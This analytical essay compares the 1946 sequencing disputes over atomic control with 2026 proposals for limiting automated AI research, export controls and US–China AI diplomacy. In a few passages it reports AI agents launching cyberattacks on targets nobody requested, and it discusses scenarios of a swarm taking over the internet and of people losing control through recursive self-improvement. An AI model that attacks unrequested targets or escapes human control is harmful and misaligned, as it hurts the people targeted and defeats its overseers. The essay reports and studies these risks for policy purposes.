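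Two comparisons within the Cold War are more telling because the rivals stayed the same while the inspection problem changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors just as much. By the early 1970s satellites could count missile launchers, and the two governments agreed to limit launchers without inspectors. They limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could not reliably detect the missiles.

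The other comparison is with medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. Some American officials called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the cereal. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two sides reached agreement in 1987 after they had narrowed the inspections. American engineers had designed a scanner for the gate of a Soviet missile factory. It could tell a banned missile from a similar-looking permitted one without revealing how the permitted one worked. Soviet politicians had also decided that their generals' secrecy mainly hid disorder and incompetence. Relations had improved by 1987 too, so the new inspections may not fully explain the agreement.

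The danger is smaller where inspectors can examine a technology without seeing much else. Civilian nuclear plants are large, few and separate from most of a country's armed forces, and most countries have accepted inspections of them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Spacecraft are a harder case because one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and many military and commercial systems depend on satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach an agreement in three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in a 1984 report that disclosing information through inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

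Inspection was a harder problem in 1946 than the later inspections of nuclear plants might suggest. The Soviet plants that inspectors would have visited in 1946 belonged to the bomb programme and were likely targets in an attack. Both plans also aimed to abolish atomic weapons, which is harder to check than a ceiling on their number. As Coe and Vaynman point out, a country that hides a few bombs under a limit of a hundred gains much less than one that hides a few under a limit of zero.

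They suggest a neutral third party could ease the problem by reporting only whether a country had complied. The Atomic Development Authority could in principle have done this. But the inspected country has to believe the inspectors will not pass on what they see, and Skobeltsyn expected any such body to be American in practice. The CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq suggests this fear was reasonable.

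### What the example leaves out

In the worked example, both countries know that the other values the finished system at 3, but real governments have to guess. A second mover that did not want the system at all would still reply in the first three rounds, because with each reply it gives up 2.5 and gets another slice worth 3. It would stop in the fourth. The first mover cannot tell such a cheat from a sincere partner until the last slice, and it should hand that slice over only if it thinks the chance that its partner is sincere is at least 42%. Acheson hoped that the early stages would reveal bad faith, but in this example they would not, because a cheat would cooperate until the last round.

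Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out that a costly signal can reassure the other side if a trustworthy state is more willing than an untrustworthy one to run risks for the sake of cooperation. A government with bad intentions would then not want to copy the gesture. In Kydd's *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000), small first gestures help to build trust among several players. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model of mistrust between states in laboratory experiments and reported strong support, although the participants faced much lower stakes than states do.

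Bush and Groves's proposal to store bomb material as bars might have been a useful signal of this kind, because a government planning to threaten the Soviet Union would have been reluctant to make it. But the United States could have reversed the step, so a suspicious observer might have thought it proved little.

The example also assumes that each country sees every step correctly. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a chapter on conflict under imperfect information, distinguishes three ways this can fail. A state may be unsure what its adversary wants or is capable of, misread what the adversary has done, or not know what the adversary has seen or how far the adversary now trusts it. A lost shipment of uranium could look like theft, and a government that had done nothing wrong might not realise that the other side had stopped trusting it. If one missed step ends the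 deal, an honest mistake would do as much damage as a betrayal.

The terms of the deal are also fixed in advance and equal, whereas in a real negotiation each side wants a larger share. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a tension, which it traces to Schelling, between the shared benefits of an agreement and each party's wish for the best possible terms. Two governments could solve every problem of enforcement and still each hold out for better terms. Its atomic monopoly gave the United States more reason to hold out in 1946.

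The example's most serious omission is a betrayal that a country cannot survive. In the example, a betrayed country loses one slice, stops, and is not much worse off. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, because the one who is betrayed cannot retaliate in a later round. In 1946 a betrayal could have meant an atomic attack on a country with no atomic weapons of its own. For a government that takes this possibility seriously, the loss from going first may be far greater than 2.5, or even 10.

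## Who is asked to accept limits first on automated AI research

In 1946 the American and Soviet governments each told the other exactly what to do first. Most of the proposals in 2026 for limiting automated AI research come from American companies, their employees and their critics, while governments have been much vaguer.

### How far the automation has gone

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing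 about four times as much as they would without AI, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Writing code is only part of research, so the experiments are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up threefold on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

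In another experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

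Humans still make most of the decisions about what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. The test favors the models because Anthropic picked moments when the human had erred and another Claude model judged the answers, so the improvement over five months is better evidence than either score.

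Company leaders used stronger language by the autumn. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). ABC News reported the same month that leading laboratories thought self-improving systems were near (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). These companies benefit when investors believe them. Even so, Amodei wrote at the end of November that AI could not yet manage "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

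The figures also show how fast the loss from stopping has grown. If Anthropic's staff really produce four times as much with AI as without it, giving up AI assistance would cut the company's research output by three quarters. In 2024, when Claude wrote hardly any of the code, the loss would have been very small. This matches the worked example in which the loss grows each round, and it gives every laboratory more to fear from going first.

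### Export controls, a limit on one side only

No government appears to have formally demanded that a rival limit its automated AI research first. Neither the United States nor China seems to have published a proposal like Baruch's plan or Gromyko's draft treaty.

The United States does restrict what China can do, through export controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls limit compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank in Washington, the United States chose to restrict compute because it is scarce and passes through supply chains that the United States can influence, while China has advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people. Automated research needs a lot of compute, because thousands of automated researchers are of little use without chips to run them and their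 experiments.

Supporters present the controls as a way to stay ahead. Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June that they were important to preserving American technological, economic and national-security advantages, and that America must win the AI race. In a paper on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic similarly argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the policy and traces it partly to "compute governance", the idea that whoever controls computing power can control AI.

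No comparable limit binds American companies. The US government has occasionally intervened in what they release. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic in the summer of 2026 to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. That restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from using its own models to build better ones.

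The export controls limit China and not the United States, but they differ from the rival-first order in Baruch's plan, which included a later step for the leader. The controls come with no promise that American companies will slow their research once China has done something in return. China also never agreed to them, so it has no obligations to meet and no way to complete its part of a bargain.

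The controls are also an imprecise way to limit automated research. They reduce the number of chips that Chinese companies have, but a company can still devote all of its remaining chips to automating research. Companies can also get around the controls by smuggling chips or by renting computing power in data centres outside China. Amodei's September essay asked Washington to crack down on both, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

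### Proposals to stop together

In its June report, Anthropic proposed something closer to having all parties accept limits at the same time. In a passage quoted by Scientific American, the company wrote, "We believe it would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing. The pause would give society and alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, time to catch up.

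Under Anthropic's conditions for a pause, as the Council on Foreign Relations quotes them, several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to agree "to stop under the same conditions". Each would also need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* points out that the company made no unilateral pledge. Anthropic reasoned that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve much less for safety.

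A joint pause with good verification protects every laboratory from being overtaken by one that keeps working. But somebody has to build the verification system before the pause can start, and companies would keep automating their research in the meantime. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues that the race cannot slow down, lists time among the main obstacles. A government that disliked the idea could also agree to it in principle and then let the technical talks run for years.

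In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

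The statement does not call for a slowdown or say which country should accept limits first. This probably helped it get so many signatures, since people who disagree about China can all want better verification. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI more bluntly described a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

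### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay went further than the staff statement by proposing immediate steps. He considered them urgent because AI research was accelerating and because a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

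His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access of the kind that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and he wanted governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise make this difficult.
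3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in this order. He defined "pacing" as taking enough time to make models safe, a definition that does not require anyone to halt training.

The essay limited how far democracies should slow down alone. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical response, summarises the passage as saying that they can slow only by the lead that American companies hold over Chinese ones. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead, and Amodei thought those projects would run the alignment risks and be able to dominate democracies militarily. He also wanted the export controls to continue, and in November he described the third step as coordination with China on safety "while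 also holding the line on export controls".

The November essay outlined American legislation for the second step. Its main limit on automated research is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day waiting period itself, and it delayed one run of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks.

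Amodei would have American companies accept evaluators and perhaps a waiting period before China accepted anything, but only within the limits of their lead. They would keep their advantage throughout, while China stayed under a restriction it never accepted. This order is therefore not leader-first, but it is not purely rival-first either, because American restraint does not wait for Chinese restraint.

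If American companies can slow only by the size of their lead, the export controls let them slow for longer by lengthening that lead. In effect, China bears part of the burden of the American slowdown by having fewer chips. Limits on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may have the same effect. Amodei said he wanted such limits in remarks reported by EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). But if Chinese companies advance partly by copying American models, an American slowdown would also slow them, and it would use up less of the lead than if they advanced independently.

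The plan is weakest at the third step, because it is hard to see what China would get. Relaxing the controls is probably the largest concession the United States could make, and Amodei rules it out in advance. China would receive the benefit of a safer technology and American restraint, some of which it would already have had without agreeing to anything. In the worked example's terms, this is enough only if China values the finished system of control, S, very highly. The embedded evaluators do not help much either. They could show Americans that a company was keeping its word, but Beijing would have to trust reports from outside groups that Chinese officials had no part in choosing, such as the American research organisation METR.

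Other critics objected to who was making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to the essay, so the proposal also had support from companies trailing Anthropic. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it. Amodei had told CBS News that he held "a hawkish position on China".

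### Pausing first, or never slowing down

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants the United States to accept limits first. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is the group's reply to the November essay and argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would pause to gain time and "signal seriousness to China", then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

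This asks the leader to go first, but at much less risk than what Gromyko asked for. The United States would lose the time it spent paused but keep its chips, staff and models. Because the pause would be easy to reverse, it would also be a weaker signal, since a suspicious Chinese official might expect the Americans to resume at the first disappointment. China would also need a way to verify the pause. Outsiders can see that a company has stopped releasing models, but they can't easily see whether it has stopped using them for its own research.

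Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so international coordination is probably unavoidable. Even on Amodei's own numbers, if the lead is shorter than a year, American companies cannot gain that extra year or two by slowing down without falling behind, so he also needs China's agreement.

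Lifland's estimates suggest that a waiting period could quickly use up a lead. On the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, a 60-to-90-day period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If American companies were six months ahead and Chinese companies kept their pace, the policy would use up a third of the lead by the first milestone and most of it by the second. The 14-day version would delay the milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would set progress back by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Lifland describes all these estimates as medians of wide distributions.

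President Trump took the opposite view from both men. On 13 September he played down calls for the government to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). If he is right, any slowdown that China does not match helps China, and the leading country should not go first, however small the step.

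The argument holds only if China would keep its pace while the United States slowed, the slowdown would last longer than the American lead, and being ahead in AI models would translate into power. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he questions the last condition because a country also needs factories, energy, minerals and engineers to turn a better model into a better army. He adds that people who fear a Chinese lead assume that very powerful AI systems will stay obedient to the government that owns them, which the safety researchers doubt.

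Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work before the American lead became permanent. China would then be like Fearon's declining state. So a government that refuses every slowdown to stay safe may make itself a target.

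The proposals leave each side exposed to different losses if the other never does its part.

| Position | Who is limited first | Who is limited later | If the second step never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls alone | China, in the chips it can obtain | Nobody | China has less compute; the United States has lost chip sales |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | All frontier laboratories together | Nobody | Nobody has stopped, and the race continues |
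| Amodei, autumn 2026 | American companies, within their lead; China through export controls | China, by agreement | The United States has spent part of its lead but keeps the controls |
| AI Futures Project, December 2026 | The United States, by pausing | China, by agreement | The United States has lost the time it paused, and resumes |

In the first week of December, EconoTimes reported that Amodei thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, although he doubted such an agreement would last. This is a little softer than his November essay, in which he called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and it brings him back towards the simultaneous pause his company described in June.

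### What the governments did in September

Washington and Beijing had been preparing to discuss AI since the spring. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the meeting with making the handling of AI issues more pragmatic. By July the two governments were planning talks, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by the Washington Examiner, expected them to look for agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. That aim is modest, but governments need to agree on what they are limiting before they can limit it. Bessent was not neutral on the subject, and Amodei's essay cites him for the view that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger.

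Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington on 24 September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Associated Press said the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House said the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

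The incident channel does not limit either country's research. It may still be useful, because a government that can telephone its rival after an accident is less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. Both sides took this step together, and it was easy to agree on because neither had to give up anything, so it is weak evidence of whether either would accept a limit that required a sacrifice.

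Trump soon discouraged anything more ambitious. On 2 October 2026, The Star reported that he had turned down calls to work with China on AI safety despite the progress at the summit (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

At home, Trump chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on what he calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

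Amodei welcomed the accord because it encouraged companies across the industry to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It appears to be a small move by the leader that asks nothing of China in return. But the companies agreed to more supervision of their work without agreeing to do less of it, and any of them can leave. A Chinese official deciding whether the United States was serious about slowing down would find little in the accord to rely on.

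### Chinese statements

In 1946 the Soviet Union demanded that the United States stop first, but the Chinese government has not publicly made the same demand. Xi treated the two countries as equals in his remarks at the White House, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He said that both had strong AI capabilities and might compete but could cooperate even more. He also said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", continue their dialogue, and work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

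Xi also said that AI must stay under human control. This overlaps with Amodei's speed limit, because Amodei defines full recursive self-improvement as a process without human intervention or understanding. Both governments might therefore be able to support a ban on that process in principle, though Xi named no limit or date.

His line about not guarding against each other conflicts with export controls, whose purpose is to guard against China. Chinese officials were more direct about this when Amodei published his September essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. The commerce ministry also criticised the essay, and Castillo and Chan report that the state-run *Global Times* dismissed it in an editorial. They describe Beijing as accusing the United States of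 trying to hold China back.

The essay's poor reception is understandable. A Chinese reader would have seen an American executive ask for a global slowdown and, in the same text, ask that China remain cut off from the best chips. Whatever Amodei intended, his request looks to Beijing much as the sequence the Americans proposed in 1946 looked to Moscow. Both appear to let the leader keep its advantage until the end. Unlike the 1946 proposal, however, the essay also asked American companies to accept limits immediately, and the official Chinese replies did not address that request.

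Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, with particular attention to the Global South, and has promoted China as a pioneer of open-source AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has called for China to speed up building a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Neither proposal makes Chinese safety measures conditional on American ones. Open-source release would complicate any limit on research, though, because nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded.

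A centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai has examined the simultaneous option in an analysis of Anthropic's June report. It read the proposal as a conditional, collective pause in which laboratories in several countries would suspend work together, subject to effective verification. It called the company's reason for not stopping alone pragmatic. The analysis is a fair account of the American position and has none of the hostility of the official replies to Amodei, perhaps because the June pause would put Chinese and American laboratories under the same conditions. But it analyses somebody else's proposal and is a poor guide to what the Chinese government would accept.

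Some Chinese commentators also doubt that the United States is the leader. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships with 28 countries that China had announced that month at a conference in Shanghai. At about the same time, Trump claimed that the United States was ahead, and by some measures Chinese models were as capable as American ones. In 1946 everyone knew which country had the bomb. If Washington and Beijing each believe they are ahead, or soon will be, they could both agree that the leader should move first and still disagree about which of them must do so.

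## Where the atomic parallel holds and where it fails

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. Critics of the analogy object that a bomb is a narrow military device, while AI has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that differences can be instructive too, since they can help explain why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. A difference matters to the order of steps if it makes a country that is behind more or less willing to accept limits first.

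### A lead of months

American planners in 1946 expected to stay ahead for years. One war plan, code-named Pincher, assumed that the atomic monopoly would most probably last until 1956, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. The monopoly ended in 1949, after four years. The American lead in AI is a matter of months, and estimates of it depend on what testers measure.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. It measures the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the gap was 93 days. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and 52 days when it began selling access on 23 October (Willison,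 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in skill at cyberattacks, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

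The gap tends to look larger on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model scored 14 points below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a public software engineering test and 38 points below it on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the longer estimates are closer to the truth.

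All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in July that the American lead was larger if unreleased models were counted, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). He was arguing against regulation, and Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too. The tests also don't measure how fast a laboratory can improve its own models, which is what a limit on automated research would restrict.

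A lead this short makes a demand that the rival stop first harder to accept, because the rival loses little by refusing. If it carries on as before, it can expect to reach the leader's present position within months. Any careful procedure would also take longer than the lead lasts. The UN commission of 1946 needed 28 weeks to vote on its first report, about twice Raschka's 93 days. But a country that stopped three months behind would have nearly the same models as the leader, whereas the Soviet Union would have stopped with no bomb. That makes the demand easier to accept, but only if the leader stops soon afterwards.

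### What each side would show and give up

In 1946 Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The American plan called for the Soviet Union to disclose information about both before the United States decided whether to proceed. China has already disclosed much of its scientific progress in AI. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers, which no American could have done with a Soviet reactor. Early disclosure is therefore easier for China than it was for the Soviet Union, although China's unreleased models remain secret.

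Data centres and chips take the place of ore and plants. Hatz cites Baker, a researcher on AI treaties, who argues that checking an AI agreement could be about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips. Other work in the review is less hopeful, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect than uranium, and because anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them. An attacker could also use a list of data centres to choose targets. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal that Hatz describes, states would threaten each other's AI infrastructure to deter each other from seeking dominance. But the largest data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide, so China would lose less secrecy by declaring them than the Soviet Union would have lost by showing its mines.

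Counting chips would not be enough, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers or to automate research. To tell the difference, inspectors would probably need research logs, which contain the methods a competitor most wants. Even a small disclosure can help a rival. In 1945 Groves removed a reference to an unforeseen problem in the Hanford reactors, called poisoning, from the second edition of the Smyth report. Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the removal. A laboratory's logs would show its failed experiments as well as its successes, so a rival could avoid repeating the failures. A demand that the other side be bound first is therefore at least as hard to accept here as it was in 1946.

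A rival that accepted limits on automated AI research first would also get a less reliable concession in return than under the Baruch Plan. Inspectors could have watched the United States take apart its bombs, and rebuilding them would have taken a year or so. A company that stops automated research still has its chips, models and staff, and can start again the same day. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. If the leader cheated, the rival could restart its own research too, but it would not get back the time it had lost.

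The two cases may differ most in the consequences of that lost time, because automated research might speed itself up. The American stockpile grew from nine bombs in mid-1946 to 50 in 1948, but the bombs already built did nothing to speed up the making of the next ones.

Suppose a rival three months behind stops its research and the leader is due to stop a year later. If the leader keeps its old pace, it will be 15 months ahead when it stops. If automation doubles its pace for the first six months and doubles it again for the next six, it will make 36 months of progress in that year and be 39 months ahead. The leader has the same worry about stopping first, because a rival working at double pace would close a three-month gap in six weeks.

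These numbers are invented, and research may not compound in this way. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who think procurement and production would slow everything down, and others who expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. But a government asked to stop first has to consider the bad case, in which it falls further behind with each month the leader delays. This makes a demand to be bound first much harder to accept than it was in 1946.

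Zaidi and Dafoe list several other differences between early atomic energy and AI, though they do not apply them to the order of steps.

| Difference | Effect on a rival-first demand |
|---|---|
| Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, while the accident risks of AI are subtle and depend on theory | Harder: a rival that doubts the danger has little reason to accept limits at all |
| More bombs add little once a country can be sure of striking back, while AI has no obvious level at which more stops being useful | Harder: a country that is behind cannot settle for "enough" |
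| Atomic energy had no clear economic value in the 1940s, while AI is already a major industry | Harder: the rival gives up income as well as power |
| The great powers of 1946 had incompatible economic systems and more directly opposed interests than those of today | Easier, although Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021, before the main American chip controls |
| The great powers of 1946 knew less about each other | Easier: each side can better judge what the other intends |

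### When the leader's own research endangers it

The American bombs of 1946 threatened other countries. Keeping the bombs might provoke an arms race, but they were not going to act against the United States on their own. If a country's AI research could produce systems that the country cannot control, limiting that research might protect the country even if its rival gave nothing in return.

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has three dangers. A rival might win, or the race might start a war, and both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is that people lose control of AI altogether. Recursive self-improvement could make systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them, and countries in a race have a reason to neglect safety work because it takes time. The winner might then have a system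 it could not control. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China, which they do not think is yet set on racing to superintelligence.

If the leader believes this, the rival can more easily accept being bound first. In the earlier worked example, a country lost 10 by giving up its advantage and gained 3 from the finished system, so it would not keep a promise to give up its advantage at the end. Suppose the leader also expects its own unchecked research to do it harm worth 8. Stopping that research then leaves it with a net loss of only 2, which is less than the 3 it gains, so it has reason to keep its promise and the rival can go first. The rival may also benefit from its own restraint, since its research could escape control too.

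The leader gains the most from stopping its own research when it stops last. Once the rival has stopped, the leader's research is the main danger left, and stopping removes it. If the leader stops first and the rival continues, the rival might lose control of a system a few months later, and the leader would be in danger anyway.

But the danger comes partly from haste. Once its rival has stopped, a leader can continue slowly and test carefully. If this reduced the expected harm from 8 to 2, the leader would again give up 8 by stopping, in return for a system worth 3, and it would break its promise. The argument from self-interest is therefore strongest if automated research is dangerous even at a careful pace.

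The rival also has to believe that the leader is afraid. American company heads have said they are, but Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and a Chinese official would probably give more weight to what the companies do than to what they say. A leader that announces it will restrain itself for its own good also has less to bargain with, because the rival may wait for a concession it expects to get without giving anything in return. Zaidi and Dafoe report the historian John Lewis Gaddis's view that Truman lost bargaining advantage in late 1945 by unilaterally committing the United States to international control.

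Small safety measures could even backfire. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which Stafford and colleagues found that investment in safety can raise total risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. They also found that races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, so a leader that slows down a little may increase the danger by letting its rival catch up. These results come from a model, but they are a reason to distinguish a limit on research from a safety programme that leaves the pace of research unchanged.

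Whether the leader gains from restraint depends mostly on how likely it is to lose control of its systems. If that is very unlikely, only the first two dangers remain, and the leader's position is much like that of the United States in 1946.

### Companies instead of governments

The American government owned its bombs and the plants that made them. If Truman had signed a treaty and the Senate had approved it, he could have ordered Hanford to close. A president who promised to limit automated AI research would first have to bind private companies, probably through a new law. Zaidi and Dafoe expected the private sector to keep advancing AI whatever governments did. Governments have more influence than this suggests, as the Trump administration showed this summer when it pressed Anthropic to disable two models. But stopping a company from offering a product is much easier than supervising its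 research.

A rival-first order is harder to carry out now than in 1946 in one respect, which is the number of organisations to be controlled. In 1946, a single Soviet committee under Beria ran the whole programme. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. China would have to control all of those dozens before the United States controlled its three. If one small Chinese company broke the rules, Washington could say that China had not completed its step and refuse to take its own.

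Private ownership also weakens each government's promise in a way that neither side had to consider in 1946. A government could sign an agreement in good faith and then find that a company had broken it, or it could encourage the violation and deny knowing about it. The other side might not be able to tell which had happened. Companies also face pressure to continue the research, because one that stops loses customers and investors to any competitor that does not.

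Limits on AI research are in some ways easier to accept because companies do much of the work. Companies sell access to their models and publish results, so outsiders learn things that a weapons programme would hide. A company can also accept a limit or let in evaluators before any treaty exists. Gromyko's reliance on national laws to punish violators would work better for AI than for the bomb, because a government can prosecute a company, and might want to if the company's research frightened it. The government would be less willing if it regarded the company as a national champion.

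On balance, private ownership makes a demand that the rival be bound first harder to accept and to carry out. A leading country with only a few AI companies could more easily accept limits first, since it would have fewer research programmes to supervise and its rival would have fewer to watch.

### Four lessons from 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the negotiations of the 1940s are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made their decisions instead of relying on that outcome. Writers on AI have still drawn firm lessons from the failure of the negotiations, and some of these lessons conflict.

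One lesson is to offer equal terms early. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Soviet attack on the plan's stages fits this reading. But nobody knows whether fairer terms would have worked. The United States never formally proposed Stimson's September 1945 idea that everyone stop at once, and Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms were.

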